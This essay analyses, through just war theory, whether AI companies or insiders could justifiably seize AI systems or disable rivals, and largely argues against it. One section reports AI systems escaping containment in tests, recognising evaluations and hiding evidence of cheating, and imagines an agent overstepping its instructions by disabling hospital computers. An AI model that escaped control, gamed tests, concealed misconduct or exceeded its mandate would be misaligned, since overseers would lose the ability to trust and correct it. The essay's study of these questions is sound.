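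OpenAI (2023) announced that a committee of two directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to review the events around Altman's removal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted in haste, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

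OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor, by then the board's chair, as saying that the old board had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the instability that followed. He called the dispute a breakdown in trust unrelated to product safety or finances. This account deserves some caution because OpenAI released only a summary of the review and had rehired Altman before the review began. Gold and Delouya report that at the trial in 2026, former directors and executives accused Altman of dishonesty and testified that he had resisted the board's oversight. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder who played a major part in the dismissal, said he had spent months gathering evidence.

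The board had formal authority, because the company's rules gave it the decision, but it lacked recognised authority, because the people whose cooperation it needed did not accept its decision. The employees had no formal say in who ran OpenAI, but it could hardly operate without them. Their success does not prove that they had a right to decide, because workers who can leave together have leverage whether or not they are right. Some of these workers also had a lot of money at stake. *Principles for the AGI Race*, by former employee William Saunders, describes exit agreements under which people who criticised the company could lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI has since taken steps to withdraw those terms.

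The episode is weak evidence about seizures, because nobody took control of an AI system without legal right and, on Taylor's account, the quarrel did not concern safety. Employees might not be able to undo a seizure as they undid the dismissal. They won because OpenAI needed them, and a group with sufficiently capable AI might not need anybody who could quit. A secret seizure would also share the faults that WilmerHale found in the dismissal, since it would give no warning or hearing to the people it displaced, and unlike the dismissal it would be illegal.

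### Buchanan's exception in a working democracy

Buchanan allows people to use force without authority where nobody can confer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this exception with what it calls Hobbesian contexts, in which revolutionaries have no institutions to work through. The Russian Revolution began in such a context, but the American revolutionaries had colonial legislatures in which they had already learned to organise and lead. An AI company in a country with working courts, legislatures and elections is even further from Hobbesian conditions than the colonists were.

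Buchanan first requires that the group be able to lift everyone out of insecurity. A company might claim this if its AI could end the danger. But Buchanan is thinking of people who live amid violence, for whom almost any order would be an improvement. Citizens of a stable democracy already have basic security, and a seizure that went wrong could take it away.

Force must also be the only means. According to the encyclopedia, even people whom the state shuts out of legal politics may not need a revolution, because they can still protest, strike or disobey. Employees of an AI company in a free country can do all of these things and also vote.

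The condition that no institution could confer authority is not met, because a legislature can pass a law that allows a regulator to take over a dangerous system. If the legislature considers such a law and rejects it, it has used its authority, and the law's supporters have lost the argument for now.

A group can't rely on Buchanan's allowance for a lack of unanimity just because people disagree, since it has to meet all the conditions together. People in every free country disagree about important matters, but disagreement is an obstacle mainly where no institution can settle it. *Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* similarly argues that the lack of unanimous consent often blocks a collective decision among private people who stand as equals, while a legitimate state can decide without every citizen's consent.

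A sincere group could commit to fair means and the least coercion that would work. It would have more trouble helping to build legitimate institutions, since it would begin by bypassing existing ones.

Finally, the group must publicly promise to give up power if legitimate institutions choose someone else. In a working democracy, those institutions have already chosen someone else, so the group would have to hand over control on the first day. Only staff carrying out a very limited seizure could do that without defeating their purpose, by giving the system to a regulator at once.

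Promises to hand over power later deserve little trust. Altman testified that Musk had wanted "total control" of any for-profit OpenAI at the start and had promised to reduce it over time. Altman didn't believe him, because in his experience the leaders of successful startups rarely give up power. He also said that when the cofounders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk controlled it and died, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. Altman was defending himself against Musk's lawsuit, and his observation about startup leaders also applies to him, as former directors had complained about his own resistance to oversight.

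The exception is most plausible in an emergency so sudden that a legislature could not meet in time. Even then, it would justify only keeping a system safe until officials could decide what to do with it. Companies that have warned of such an emergency for years would struggle to explain why they had not asked for authority earlier.

### People at risk in every country

A stronger reply for defenders of seizure is that a legislature represents only its own citizens, while an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere. No institution represents everyone at risk. If the relevant community is humanity, then nobody can confer authority, and Buchanan's condition is met after all. This argument also counts against AI developers, because if the United States Congress cannot authorise a seizure on behalf of Indonesians, it is hard to see how it could authorise an American company to risk Indonesians'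 lives.

International law lends this reply some support. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base it on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty when delay could lead to irreversible harm. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about the size of the risk. They think no legal framework yet addresses extinction, though existing rules deal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety.

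If Druzin and colleagues are right, states are neglecting a duty, but it doesn't follow that a company acquires the states' powers. When a city fails to repair a dangerous bridge, a local builder may warn drivers and perhaps block the road, but he may not tax his neighbours to pay for a new bridge. The analogy leaves room for a company to intervene briefly against an immediate danger, but it doesn't support a company that wants to decide permanently who may develop AI.

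The lack of a world institution weakens every government's authority over the problem, but a company has even less authority. A coalition of governments would represent billions of people, though some of them badly. Governments can also combine their authority without a world parliament. *Public war and the requirement of legitimate authority* gives the example of the Korean War, in which the American government decided for Americans and the South Korean government consented for South Koreans. That consent removed a constraint that would otherwise have forbidden the United States to interfere, without giving South Korea any authority over the United States. In the same way, many governments could each consent, for their own people, to joint action against a dangerous project. Some would refuse, and dictators would consent without asking anyone, but a company acting alone would lack even this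 much consent.

The defender could turn to Buchanan, who argues in his work on foreign intervention that outsiders may sometimes help a rebellion without the consent of the people rebelling. Walzer disagrees because, as *Revolution and Intervention* explains, he thinks oppressed communities keep the right to decide whether, when and how to rebel. Even Buchanan's view would not help a company much. Massimo Renzo, who has written a reply to Buchanan, notes that this view relies on structural features of revolutions as reasons to disregard a population's consent. Those reasons are much weaker outside a tyranny, because many of the people an AI company would override can speak freely, and some would refuse consent.

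### Yudkowsky on predictable force

Yudkowsky, who coined the term "pivotal act", thinks that preventing an AI catastrophe is a task for law. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, wrote after somebody had thrown a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. He accepts that law rests on force, but he thinks lawful force differs in a way that matters to the people who live under it. In a well-run state they can predict it and avoid it, and it comes from a short list of sources whose rules they can learn. A citizen who pays her taxes knows that nobody will shoot her for not paying them. A law can still be unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two thirds of his harvest, but the peasant at least knows how to stay safe. (Yudkowsky also argues that unlawful force would not stop AI development, which is a separate objection.)

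He thinks that who should decide about a dangerous product depends on who might be harmed. If it endangers only customers who understand the risk, the decision is normally between them and the company. If it harms bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can regulate it. If it can kill people on the other side of the world, governments have to deal with it by treaty. For AI, he proposes an international ban, which states would enforce militarily if diplomacy failed. He wants them to warn an offender such as North Korea plainly and in advance, because wars have started when a government misread a threat.

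The test of predictability counts against a company shutting down a rival's project, since competitors cannot obey a rule that nobody has announced. A company could try to meet the test by publishing a rule, such as that it would disable any project above a certain size. Competitors could then predict when it would use force and avoid provoking it. But any other developer could publish its own rule, so force could come from many sources, and a laboratory that obeyed one company's rule might provoke another company.

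But predictability cannot be the only difference between law and private force, because a well-run protection racket is also predictable and leaves alone the shopkeepers who pay. Yudkowsky's argument explains why people benefit from having few sources of force, but not what entitles anyone to be one of them.

One reader of the essay agrees that predictable enforcement is better than vigilantism but denies that only states can provide it. The reader argues that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament was loyal to norms the king was breaking, not because of its official position. States can also be capricious, as when officials make exceptions to their own rules. These are good reasons not to equate law with whatever a state does, but they give much less support to a company's claim to authority. Parliament was an established public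 body and could appeal to rules that the king was supposed to obey. No comparable body of rules gives one AI developer power over the others.

A company strong enough to shut down its rivals might also be too strong for anyone to make it follow its own published rule. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, argues that if AI greatly accelerates AI research, a lead of a few months could give one company systems that neither governments nor competitors could resist. "Private companies should not have the power of nation states," she writes. She is interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside party would have to check that they complied.

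### The broadest authority available

People who work on AI may have to make decisions before adequate institutions exist. Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, suggests that they seek "as broad and legitimate authority" as the circumstances allow. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, which Congress knew little about. When a risk falls on the whole world, he would ideally involve people outside the United States. He would also consult the public directly, because governments may not represent their citizens' views on a question that nobody has publicly debated.

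Saunders accepts that people cannot always consult widely, because time may be short or an enemy may learn too much. But he thinks secrecy should rest on evidence of a specific threat, not just a general fear of leaks. People can also consult others about hypothetical situations long before they arise. At the very least, somebody without a conflict of interest should take part in the decision. He worries about people with vast wealth or power at stake, and about people who have spent years building a system and making it safe, because they find it hard to think critically about what could go wrong.

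The principle treats authority as a matter of degree, which suits a world without a global legislature. But it gives little support to people planning a seizure. Safety researchers, who might lead a staff seizure, are among the people Saunders would not trust to judge the risks alone. A company that shut down its rivals would gain money and power.

A weakness of the principle is that a frightened group could claim that the agreement of five colleagues was the broadest authority its circumstances allowed. Saunders's other principles make that excuse harder. He would not give power to people nobody can hold accountable. He mentions sabotage as a possible alternative to a reckless race, but he would not condone it today, or by anyone except a government. He thinks the safest default for an employee who can no longer uphold her principles is to leave.

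Saunders followed that advice himself. He objected that under OpenAI's safety framework the chief executive remained the main decision-maker and could overrule the advisory group, with no clear role for outsiders. After the crisis of November 2023, he did not trust the old board's ability to govern or the good faith of the company's leaders, and he eventually resigned. He acknowledges that proper channels don't always work. The physicist Leo Szilárd, who had warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible, later helped petition President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using one, but the petition never reached Truman.

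### Authorisation in advance

Saunders's advice to ask hypothetical questions early suggests a way for a company to obtain real authority. A legislature could decide in advance who may declare an AI emergency and who may act in one. States have authorised private force before, when they licensed privateers, privately owned warships that could capture enemy vessels. A law could similarly permit a company to disable a dangerous system when a court ordered it to. Approval after the fact could not replace such a law, because by then people might depend too heavily on the company to withhold approval.

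An act authorised by law might no longer be a seizure, since a seizure is by definition without legal right. If a valid law allowed a company to stop a competitor in its own country, the company would be acting as a contractor for the state. Insiders who secured a system at a regulator's lawful request would be the regulator's deputies. But a national law gives nobody a right over projects abroad. If the United States authorised a company to disable a French system, the act would still be a seizure in France, and the American government would share responsibility for it.

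A treaty would remove this difficulty among the states that joined it, because each would have consented to enforcement on its own territory. If a state had not joined, the company would still have no legal right over the project, and the coalition behind the company would have to justify the action like any other use of force against a foreign country.

A state takeover is much harder to authorise. A legislature can delegate some of its powers for a limited time, but if it hands over all of them, there may be nobody left who can take them back.

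The wording of an authorisation also matters, because a law that authorised a company to do whatever was necessary would leave the real decision with the company. Legislators would need to know what they were permitting and against whom, and be free to refuse. Cotra warns that police and armed forces could come to depend entirely on one company's AI, and a government in that position could hardly refuse the company's request for more power. A company that wanted genuine authority would have to ask for it before the government became that dependent and accept the answer.

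## Reasonable chance of success

A parliament can lawfully authorise a hopeless war and send soldiers to die for nothing. Just war theorists therefore ask whether force has a reasonable chance of success. Lang (2024), in *Against the Odds*, takes this to mean a chance that is "not very low".

The requirement of a reasonable chance of success is a moral rule as well as a prudential one, because war kills people and destroys what they own, and only its results could justify that. As *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014) explains, a war with no reasonable hope of achieving its just cause and other relevant benefits is wrong because its destructiveness serves no purpose. Starting such a war is more than foolish because it wrongs other people, as a guide wrongs clients by leading them up an impossible route.

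Force that cannot succeed may also wrong the people who created the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim whose enemy has slowly given him a lethal dose of poison. No antidote exists, so killing the poisoner would not save him. McMahan thinks that people are liable only to the least harmful means of averting a threat, so the poisoner is not liable to lethal force. Frowe agrees that he is not liable, because she thinks the harm must at least be a means of averting the threat. Other philosophers hold that the poisoner lost his right not to be killed by what he did, whether or not killing him helps. If McMahan or Frowe is right, shutting down even the most reckless competitor would wrong it when the shutdown could not prevent the catastrophe.

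### Hopeless self-defence

Most people think a lone victim may fight back even when the odds are poor. In an example the encyclopedia adapts from the philosopher Daniel Statman, gunmen who want to kill Wayne have surrounded his shelter. He has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them, but only a miracle could save him. If defensive force is permissible only when it can succeed, Wayne has to die without firing. Statman thinks a theory that implies this comes close to refuting itself.

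His solution keeps the requirement but broadens what counts as success. Wayne cannot save his life by resisting, but he can protect his honour. Edmund Flanigan instead regards hopeless resistance as a fitting protest against the wrong, and others justify it by what the attackers deserve.

Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, defends the common view that a person may defend himself even when he is unlikely to succeed, but a state may not go to war at such odds. Husak (2018), in *The Vindication of Good Over Evil*, quotes her as holding that to justify his force as self-defence, the person must still believe it can fend off the threat at least to some extent.

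Uniacke traces the stricter rule for war to political authority and responsibility, which play no part in personal self-defence. Lang explains why they might matter. Onlookers admire a weak man who hits back when a stronger man corners him, and he risks only himself. When a government orders hopeless resistance, soldiers die following its orders, and the fighting also kills civilians. Lang still finds no barrier in principle to Ukraine's resistance to Russia, though he thinks Ukraine must take the casualties into account.

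Wayne would also lose his permission to shoot if his bullets would probably kill a stranger standing behind the gunmen, because he may not sacrifice her life for his honour. A group that seizes AI is in the same position, because most of the people it endangers are strangers who have not agreed to the risk.

Uniacke's reason should also apply to a company, even though it has no political authority, because a company that seizes AI takes over the decision and the responsibility that comes with it. It would be odd if people with no right to decide for others could take greater risks with those people's lives than a government could. The company also cannot defend a hopeless seizure as a protest, because it could protest against the AI race by closing its own project, which endangers nobody.

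### Averting the catastrophe and restoring lawful rule

Estimating the chance of success requires a definition of success. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, cites NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. The military outcome was never in doubt, but the country later disintegrated and slave markets appeared on its coast. Renic argues that the condition should measure success by a just peace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also requires a tolerable aftermath, though it does not specify how far into the future to look.

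By the same standard, a seizure succeeds only if it averts the catastrophe and people then live under lawful rule again. Control of an AI system is a means to this. If insiders lock out their executives and another company builds the same system a year later, the insiders have failed. If a company prevents the catastrophe but keeps its power over every other developer, it has achieved only the first of these aims. That is far better than extinction, but it leaves everyone under the kind of domination Finlay fears from generals.

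### A rival shutdown in invented figures

Suppose that a company plans a rival shutdown. All the figures here are invented, and each is the chance that a step succeeds if the earlier steps have succeeded:

- the company gains the control it needs: 0.5
- it stops its rivals everywhere, for as long as the danger lasts: 0.4
- its AI does what the company intends: 0.7
- the company gives its power back to lawful institutions: 0.5

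The first three steps avert the catastrophe, and the fourth makes the success complete:

- catastrophe averted: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.14
- full success: 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07

None of these steps is very unlikely on its own, but the whole plan has only about a one in fourteen chance of success. Even if planners are confident and give each of the four steps a 0.9 chance, the chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

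The figure of 0.14 also applies only if the catastrophe would otherwise happen. If the chance of that is only 10 per cent, the probability that the shutdown prevents a catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.14, or 0.014.

To find the step that matters most, one can suppose that the company makes a single step certain and leaves the others alone:

| Step made certain | Catastrophe averted | Full success |
|---|---|---|
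| None | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Control gained | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Rivals stopped | 0.35 | 0.175 |
| AI does what the company intends | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Power returned | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Stopping the rivals matters most because it is the least likely step. Even if the company in this example were certain to gain control, it would have a 72% chance of failing to avert the catastrophe. Planners may still concentrate on gaining control because it comes first and is the part they know how to think about.

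A seizure by staff can require fewer steps. If a single system is the whole danger, insiders who switch it off and give it to a regulator do not have to stop rivals or rely on the AI. Using the same probabilities for gaining control and handing it over, their chance of success is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If other companies are close behind, however, the insiders only delay the catastrophe. If a state takeover is meant to stop other AI projects, it requires every step that shutting down rivals does. A state takeover also gives more power to the people who are supposed to return it.

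### What coups suggest about taking and returning power

No company has attempted a rival shutdown, so the nearest evidence on the first and last steps comes from coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 attempted coups, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. The invented figure of 0.5 for gaining control therefore looks reasonable.

But Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters hold power for just seven days. The men who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 lasted three days and so count as failures. A company that wanted to prevent a catastrophe would have to stop its rivals for years. The count also leaves out plots that never became open attempts, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. This excludes plotters who gave up or were arrested before they acted, so the success rate of all plans must be lower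 than 49.7 per cent.

The success rate also varies considerably by region and period. Four of the 12 attempts in Europe succeeded, compared with 12 of the 18 worldwide from 2003 to 2010. Powell and Thyne still update their list, and added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026.

They considered a stricter definition of success, under which the plotters must install a government of their own choosing. They rejected it because nobody can reliably tell what plotters want. Coup leaders almost always say they are acting for democracy and freedom, whatever they intend.

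The record of what happens after a successful coup is less encouraging. In *Are coups good for democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues examined coups against dictatorships, where a coup has the best chance of improving matters. Democracy followed within two years of 14 per cent of the successful coups from 1950 to 1989, and 40 per cent of those from 1990 to 2015. In both periods, at least half of the successful coups produced a new dictatorship. Those that led to neither democracy nor a new dictatorship changed only the leader.

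Many attempts fail before this question arises. In the same research, 48 per cent of attempts failed during the Cold War and 63 per cent afterwards. Multiplying the rates gives a rough chance that an attempt both succeeded and led to democracy within two years:

- during the Cold War: 0.52 × 0.14, or about 7 per cent
- afterwards: 0.37 × 0.40, or about 15 per cent

Researchers disagree about whether coups make democracy more likely. Derpanopoulos and colleagues found that coups had no statistically significant effect on democratisation but clearly increased the chance that a new dictatorship would replace the old one. Michael Miller reanalysed the data and concluded that coups do help democracy. The result depends partly on whether one compares a dictatorship after a coup with the same dictatorship at other times or with the country's whole history. Derpanopoulos and colleagues replied that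 they had already reported Miller's results in an appendix, and they defended their own comparison. This dispute over what coups cause doesn't change how often democracy followed them.

Democracies that fall to coups tend to recover quickly, and their record has been better since 1990. One explanation for the improvement is foreign pressure, since a junta that needs aid has a reason to hold elections. A group that controlled the most capable AI in the world might not need aid, so it could be less likely to return power after a temporary state takeover than the record of coups suggests.

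### Yudkowsky's argument from futility

Yudkowsky concentrates on stopping the rivals, the least likely step in the example. He believes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, but he argues that unlawful force could not prevent this because impeding one executive, one researcher or one company "does not change where AI is heading".

He argues that if Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all of its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, its competitors would buy the chips it would have bought, and Nvidia would still sell everything it could make. Even if the researcher about to make the next discovery died, somebody else would make a different one a few months later.

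Yudkowsky contrasts this with causes in which partial success is worth something. Preventing one coal-fired power station leaves the world a little cooler, but closing 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of humanity. Everyone would still die, he argues, only slightly later, and the delay would be shorter than 5 per cent because research does not slow in proportion to the number of people doing it. Desperation would not change this, just as a father who is certain his child has terminal cancer cannot cure her by killing puppies.

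The argument is strong against attacks on single companies and against most staff seizures. It is weaker if the catastrophe is less certain than Yudkowsky thinks, because a delay of a few months could then be valuable. Legislators might pass a law in that time, or researchers might find a way to make the system safe. But a group that relied on this would need some reason to expect others to use the time well.

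Defenders of a pivotal act can reply that Yudkowsky's examples all remove one competitor from a crowded field, whereas a company with a decisive lead could stop all of its competitors at once. Cotra meant her argument about a lead of a few months as a warning, but a company could also read it as an opportunity. Her argument depends on AI greatly accelerating AI research, because otherwise a company three months ahead would have only a slightly better product.

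Even with a decisive lead, a company would have to meet the standard Yudkowsky sets for a ban, that it must work everywhere. He points out that data centres in Iceland would be enough to cause the catastrophe even if every other country banned them. The company would have to find every serious project, including secret ones. Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, as DeepSeek did with R1. Anyone with enough computing power can run and modify such a model, and no company can recall every copy. Chip factories would keep running, and researchers would remember what they knew. The company would therefore have to keep suppressing its rivals, which makes it less likely to give up its power.

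The company would also have to know that its lead was decisive before it acted. Competitors do not publish everything they have built, and a company that misjudged them would start a conflict it could not win. Taking longer to find out would let competitors catch up.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

The third step assumes that the company's AI will do what the company wants and nothing else. Yudkowsky (2026) describes behaviour that makes this doubtful. AI systems have broken out of containment during tests. The latest ones usually detect when they are being tested, and they may try to hide misconduct, for instance by removing the evidence after cheating on a programming test.

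An AI's ability to recognise a test is the more serious problem for anyone planning a seizure. A company cannot easily verify that its own AI is aligned, and if the AI behaves differently when it recognises a test, the company can learn little from good results about how the AI would act in a real shutdown. The company also could not rehearse the full shutdown. When an agent exceeds its limits in a test, engineers can often stop it, study what happened and try again, but during a shutdown the agent would already be at work on other people's computers. Yudkowsky similarly argues that engineers working with superhuman AI may not get the repeated attempts they are used to.

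An AI might also carry out its instructions and then go further. If a company told it to stop dangerous projects, it might disable a hospital's computers because a developer could have used them to train AI. The catastrophe, as the company defined it, would be averted, but the AI would not have done what the company intended. There is no data from which to calculate the probability of this step, so 0.7 is only a placeholder.

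### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying the four figures is correct if each is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have succeeded. People usually estimate how likely each step is on its own and then multiply, which assumes that the steps are independent. If they are not, and the separate estimates for the first three steps are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7, the chance that all three succeed could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4.

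One cause can affect every step. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company is equally likely to have a decisive lead or an ordinary one, and does not know which:

| Step | Decisive lead | Ordinary lead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control gained | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Rivals stopped | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| AI does what the company intends | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Power returned | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

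The averages are the same as before. The lead makes the first two steps much more likely, but an AI powerful enough to provide that lead may be harder to control, and a company that nobody can resist has less reason to give up its power.

If the lead affected only the first two steps, the chance of averting the catastrophe would rise from 0.14 to about 0.22, and the chance of full success from 0.07 to about 0.11. This is the most favourable version of the decisive-lead reply. When the lead affects all four steps as in the table, the results are

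- catastrophe averted: (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 2, or about 0.16
- full success: (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8) ÷ 2, or about 0.035

The company is slightly more likely to avert the catastrophe than in the original example, but only half as likely to succeed fully. These results depend on the figures chosen, but the example shows that a decisive lead can help a company take power and stop its rivals while making a return to lawful rule less likely.

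### Whether such a chance is enough

A 7 per cent chance of full success seems too low to be reasonable on the checklist view. On Lazar's view, that does not necessarily rule out the shutdown, because a low chance of success matters only in judging proportionality and last resort.

Supporters of a seizure could argue that if everyone would otherwise die, a 14 per cent chance of saving eight billion people is worth more than a billion lives in expectation. But the same arithmetic would also support a plan with a one-in-a-million chance, which is still worth 8,000 lives in expectation. Nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish such a plan from one that has no chance or one that makes the catastrophe more likely.

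A low chance of success can be enough in principle, but a minimum standard is still useful because it prevents people from justifying force with a tiny probability they have more or less invented. The standard matters most when the stakes are enormous, because when enough lives are at risk, force can seem justified even on very weak evidence that it would succeed.

### Asking an AI about the odds

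A group inside an AI company would probably ask an AI how likely its plan was to work. Renic examines this use of AI in governments' decisions about war. He admits, as Lazar does, that people overrate what force will achieve, and adds that they have also gone to war out of revenge, fear and frustration. Experts can also underrate a side's chances, as many did with Ukraine in 2022 when they expected Russia to win quickly. An AI has no grudges and could analyse far more information than a general.

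Renic nevertheless thinks that relying on AI would make these judgements worse. AI systems repeat the biases in their data, sometimes invent facts, and make mistakes that are hard to trace. Success also means something different in each conflict, so past wars may contain no useful pattern. Factors such as morale and luck help decide wars but are hard to measure. In Vietnam, American officials relied on statistics such as the number of enemy dead and badly underestimated their opponents' determination.

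He is more concerned that people who receive a precise probability may stop asking what they are trying to achieve. What a just peace is, and how much may be sacrificed for it, are moral and political questions. A system that treats war as an engineering problem can distract its users from these questions and so weaken the judgement that the success condition requires.

Both concerns apply to a seizure. There are no past cases from which an AI could learn how seizures turn out. Engineers who use AI for most of their work may also accept its answer more readily than generals would. If they ask whether they can gain control, they may get a good answer, but it will cover only the first of the four steps.

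The group might also be relying on the AI they plan to use to estimate their chance of success. If that AI does not share their aims, they can trust neither its estimate nor its obedience, and the mismatch that would ruin the plan could also hide the risk from them. An AI could still be a useful critic, especially for colleagues who all agree, if they asked it for every way the plan might fail. But they would need people outside the group to check its answer, and they cannot ask outsiders while keeping the plan secret.

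## Proportionality

A plan that would probably work may still do more harm than its success could justify. People who favour a seizure can accept this in principle, but they count the survival of humanity as the benefit, and almost any harm looks small by comparison. Whether a seizure would be proportionate depends on what else should be counted, and on how much it would change the risk of a catastrophe.

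### Narrow and wide proportionality

In *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, McMahan (2016) distinguishes two limits on harm. *Narrow proportionality* limits the harm that a defender may do to people who are liable to some harm. A soldier on the unjust side may be morally innocent and almost certain to contribute nothing important to the war. Capturing him could be proportionate, but killing him would exceed any harm to which he is liable. *Wide proportionality* limits harm to people who are not liable to it. Nothing these people have done can justify the harm, so it must be the lesser evil, meaning that it is necessary to save others who are not liable from substantially greater harm.

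Wide proportionality, which limits harm to people who are not liable to it, is stricter than narrow proportionality, which limits harm to people who are. If it is the only way to save her own life, a woman may kill three people who are trying to murder her, although three deaths are worse than one, but she may not kill three passers-by. Traditional theorists applied only the wide limit to war, because they thought every enemy soldier was liable to any harm that would weaken his side.

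If executives knew that their system might kill millions of people, taking it away from them would probably be proportionate in the narrow sense, as taking a reckless driver's keys would be. But a seizure is much more likely to fail the wide test, because most of the harm would fall on customers, citizens and foreigners who are not liable to any of it.

McMahan also distinguishes proportionality on the evidence from proportionality on the facts. Suppose a company disables a rival's system that would never have hurt anyone. On the facts, the shutdown did harm and prevented none, but it may still have been proportionate on the evidence the company had. McMahan does not decide which matters more, but people deciding whether to act have only the evidence.

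### Which goods and harms count

In *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka argues that the only goods that count towards a war's proportionality are those that belong to its just causes. The Second World War ended the Depression, but an economic benefit like that cannot make an otherwise excessive war proportionate. Some just causes, such as resisting an invasion, can justify going to war on their own, while others only strengthen an existing case. For example, disarming Iraq became a legitimate aim once Iraq had invaded Kuwait in 1990, though its weapons alone would not have justified an attack. On this view, unlike McMahan's, Israel was wrong to bomb the Osirak reactor.

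The disagreement matters because stopping a developer from building a dangerous system is a kind of disarmament. If Hurka is right, the benefit of stopping the developer counts toward proportionality only once the developer has done something seriously wrong. Supporters of a seizure would have to show that taking a large risk with other people's lives is already such a wrong.

A company might also promise that its AI would cure diseases and end poverty once its rivals were out of the way. Hurka's later chapter, *Proportionality and Necessity*, suggests that some benefits count if they come from achieving the just cause, but not if they come only from the means. Suppose Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait and driven up the price of oil. Protecting the world economy would then have counted in favour of war, because ending the conquest would itself have protected it. By this test,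 a company may count preventing the economic ruin that an AI catastrophe would have caused, but not the cures, which would come from the AI it used rather than from ending the danger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether economic goods are irrelevant in principle, since economic progress also saves lives. McMahan takes a middle position. He thinks other goods can sometimes help to offset harm to bystanders, but cannot justify doing more to liable people than their liability allows. In one of his examples, a starving state's neighbour justifiably refuses to share food because sharing would impose great hardship on its own people. The starving state might still be justified in taking the food by force, although nobody it attacked would be liable. If so, a company could give its cures some weight in justifying a seizure, but only those cures that nobody would otherwise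 have found in time.

Hurka counts almost every kind of harm against a war, including recession, lost research and the suffering of soldiers, but he does not count economic growth in its favour. A company planning a seizure would have to count all the disruption it expected to cause, even if it could count few of the side benefits.

*Proportionality and Necessity* adds that a comparison between a war's effects and what would happen without it must leave out the attacker's own future wrongs. A nation cannot justify a terrible war by saying it would otherwise start a worse one. Likewise, a company cannot justify disabling its rivals by citing a danger that its own project would create, since it could prevent that danger by stopping the project.

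### Harm done and harm allowed

Most people think killing someone is worse than letting someone die. Hurka imagines a father whose five daughters each need a different organ. He may not kill a stranger to save them, though one death is better than five. Moral views of this kind permit killing an innocent person, if at all, only to save many others, perhaps a hundred or a thousand. One reason is that people have a stronger claim not to be killed than to be rescued. If the two claims were equal, it would be permissible to kill anyone whose organs could save two other people.

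Harming people on purpose is also worse than harming them as a side effect. In an example from *Proportionality and Necessity*, a government can save 100,000 of its civilians from terrorists only by bombing another country's cities and intentionally killing 10,000 people. Many just war theorists would forbid this. They are more lenient when bombing an arms factory kills people who live nearby. If a rival shutdown accidentally cut off a hospital's computers, the resulting deaths would be a side effect. In a state takeover, by contrast, the group would deprive citizens of self-government as a means of getting its way, so this harm would weigh more.

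A victim who was not liable to a harm still has a complaint, even when the harm was justified. In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin compares a villain whom someone justifiably harms with an innocent bystander whose ribs a rescuer justifiably bruises. The rescuer owes the bystander some apology or compensation, but nobody owes the villain anything. A group that took over a country might owe compensation to almost everyone in it, and would itself decide whether to pay.

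### The harms of a seizure

The most visible harms would be deaths and disruption. A shutdown of rivals could leave hospitals or utilities without their computers, and a takeover of the state could lead to fighting, as Piłsudski's coup did.

People would also lose self-government. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three harms that humanity could suffer if AI systems took power. One is *domination*, which Finlay also fears from coups. Another is *incapacitation*, in which people can no longer build good lives, for example because they cannot get food and shelter or form social connections. The third is *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity has no influence over how civilisation develops. A seizure by humans would almost certainly involve domination, at least for a time, but kind rulers might incapacitate nobody. Bales does not count rule by a human dictator as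 disenfranchisement, because a human would still be shaping civilisation, but the difference between the two would be slight for the other eight billion people.

Like Rodin, who imagined the bloodless invader, the philosopher Richard Norman thinks political rights are not important enough to kill for. Hurka, like Frowe, replies that a threat can be more serious if it affects more people, though only up to a limit. He thinks the same of a threat that lasts longer. Even a million people may not kill someone to stop him tickling them, but a prisoner may use far more force to escape fifty years of confinement than five minutes. Hurka adds that aggressors do a graver wrong if they threaten to kill anyone who resists. He also compares a country's institutions to a home, which people may defend with more force than other property. His points about numbers and time apply especially well to a seizure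 of AI that could affect more people, and for longer, than any invasion has.

Such a loss could be permanent, because rulers with obedient AI would no longer need people who could refuse their orders. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that even the Chinese Communist Party lacks absolute control today, since many soldiers would disobey it if it did something truly terrible.

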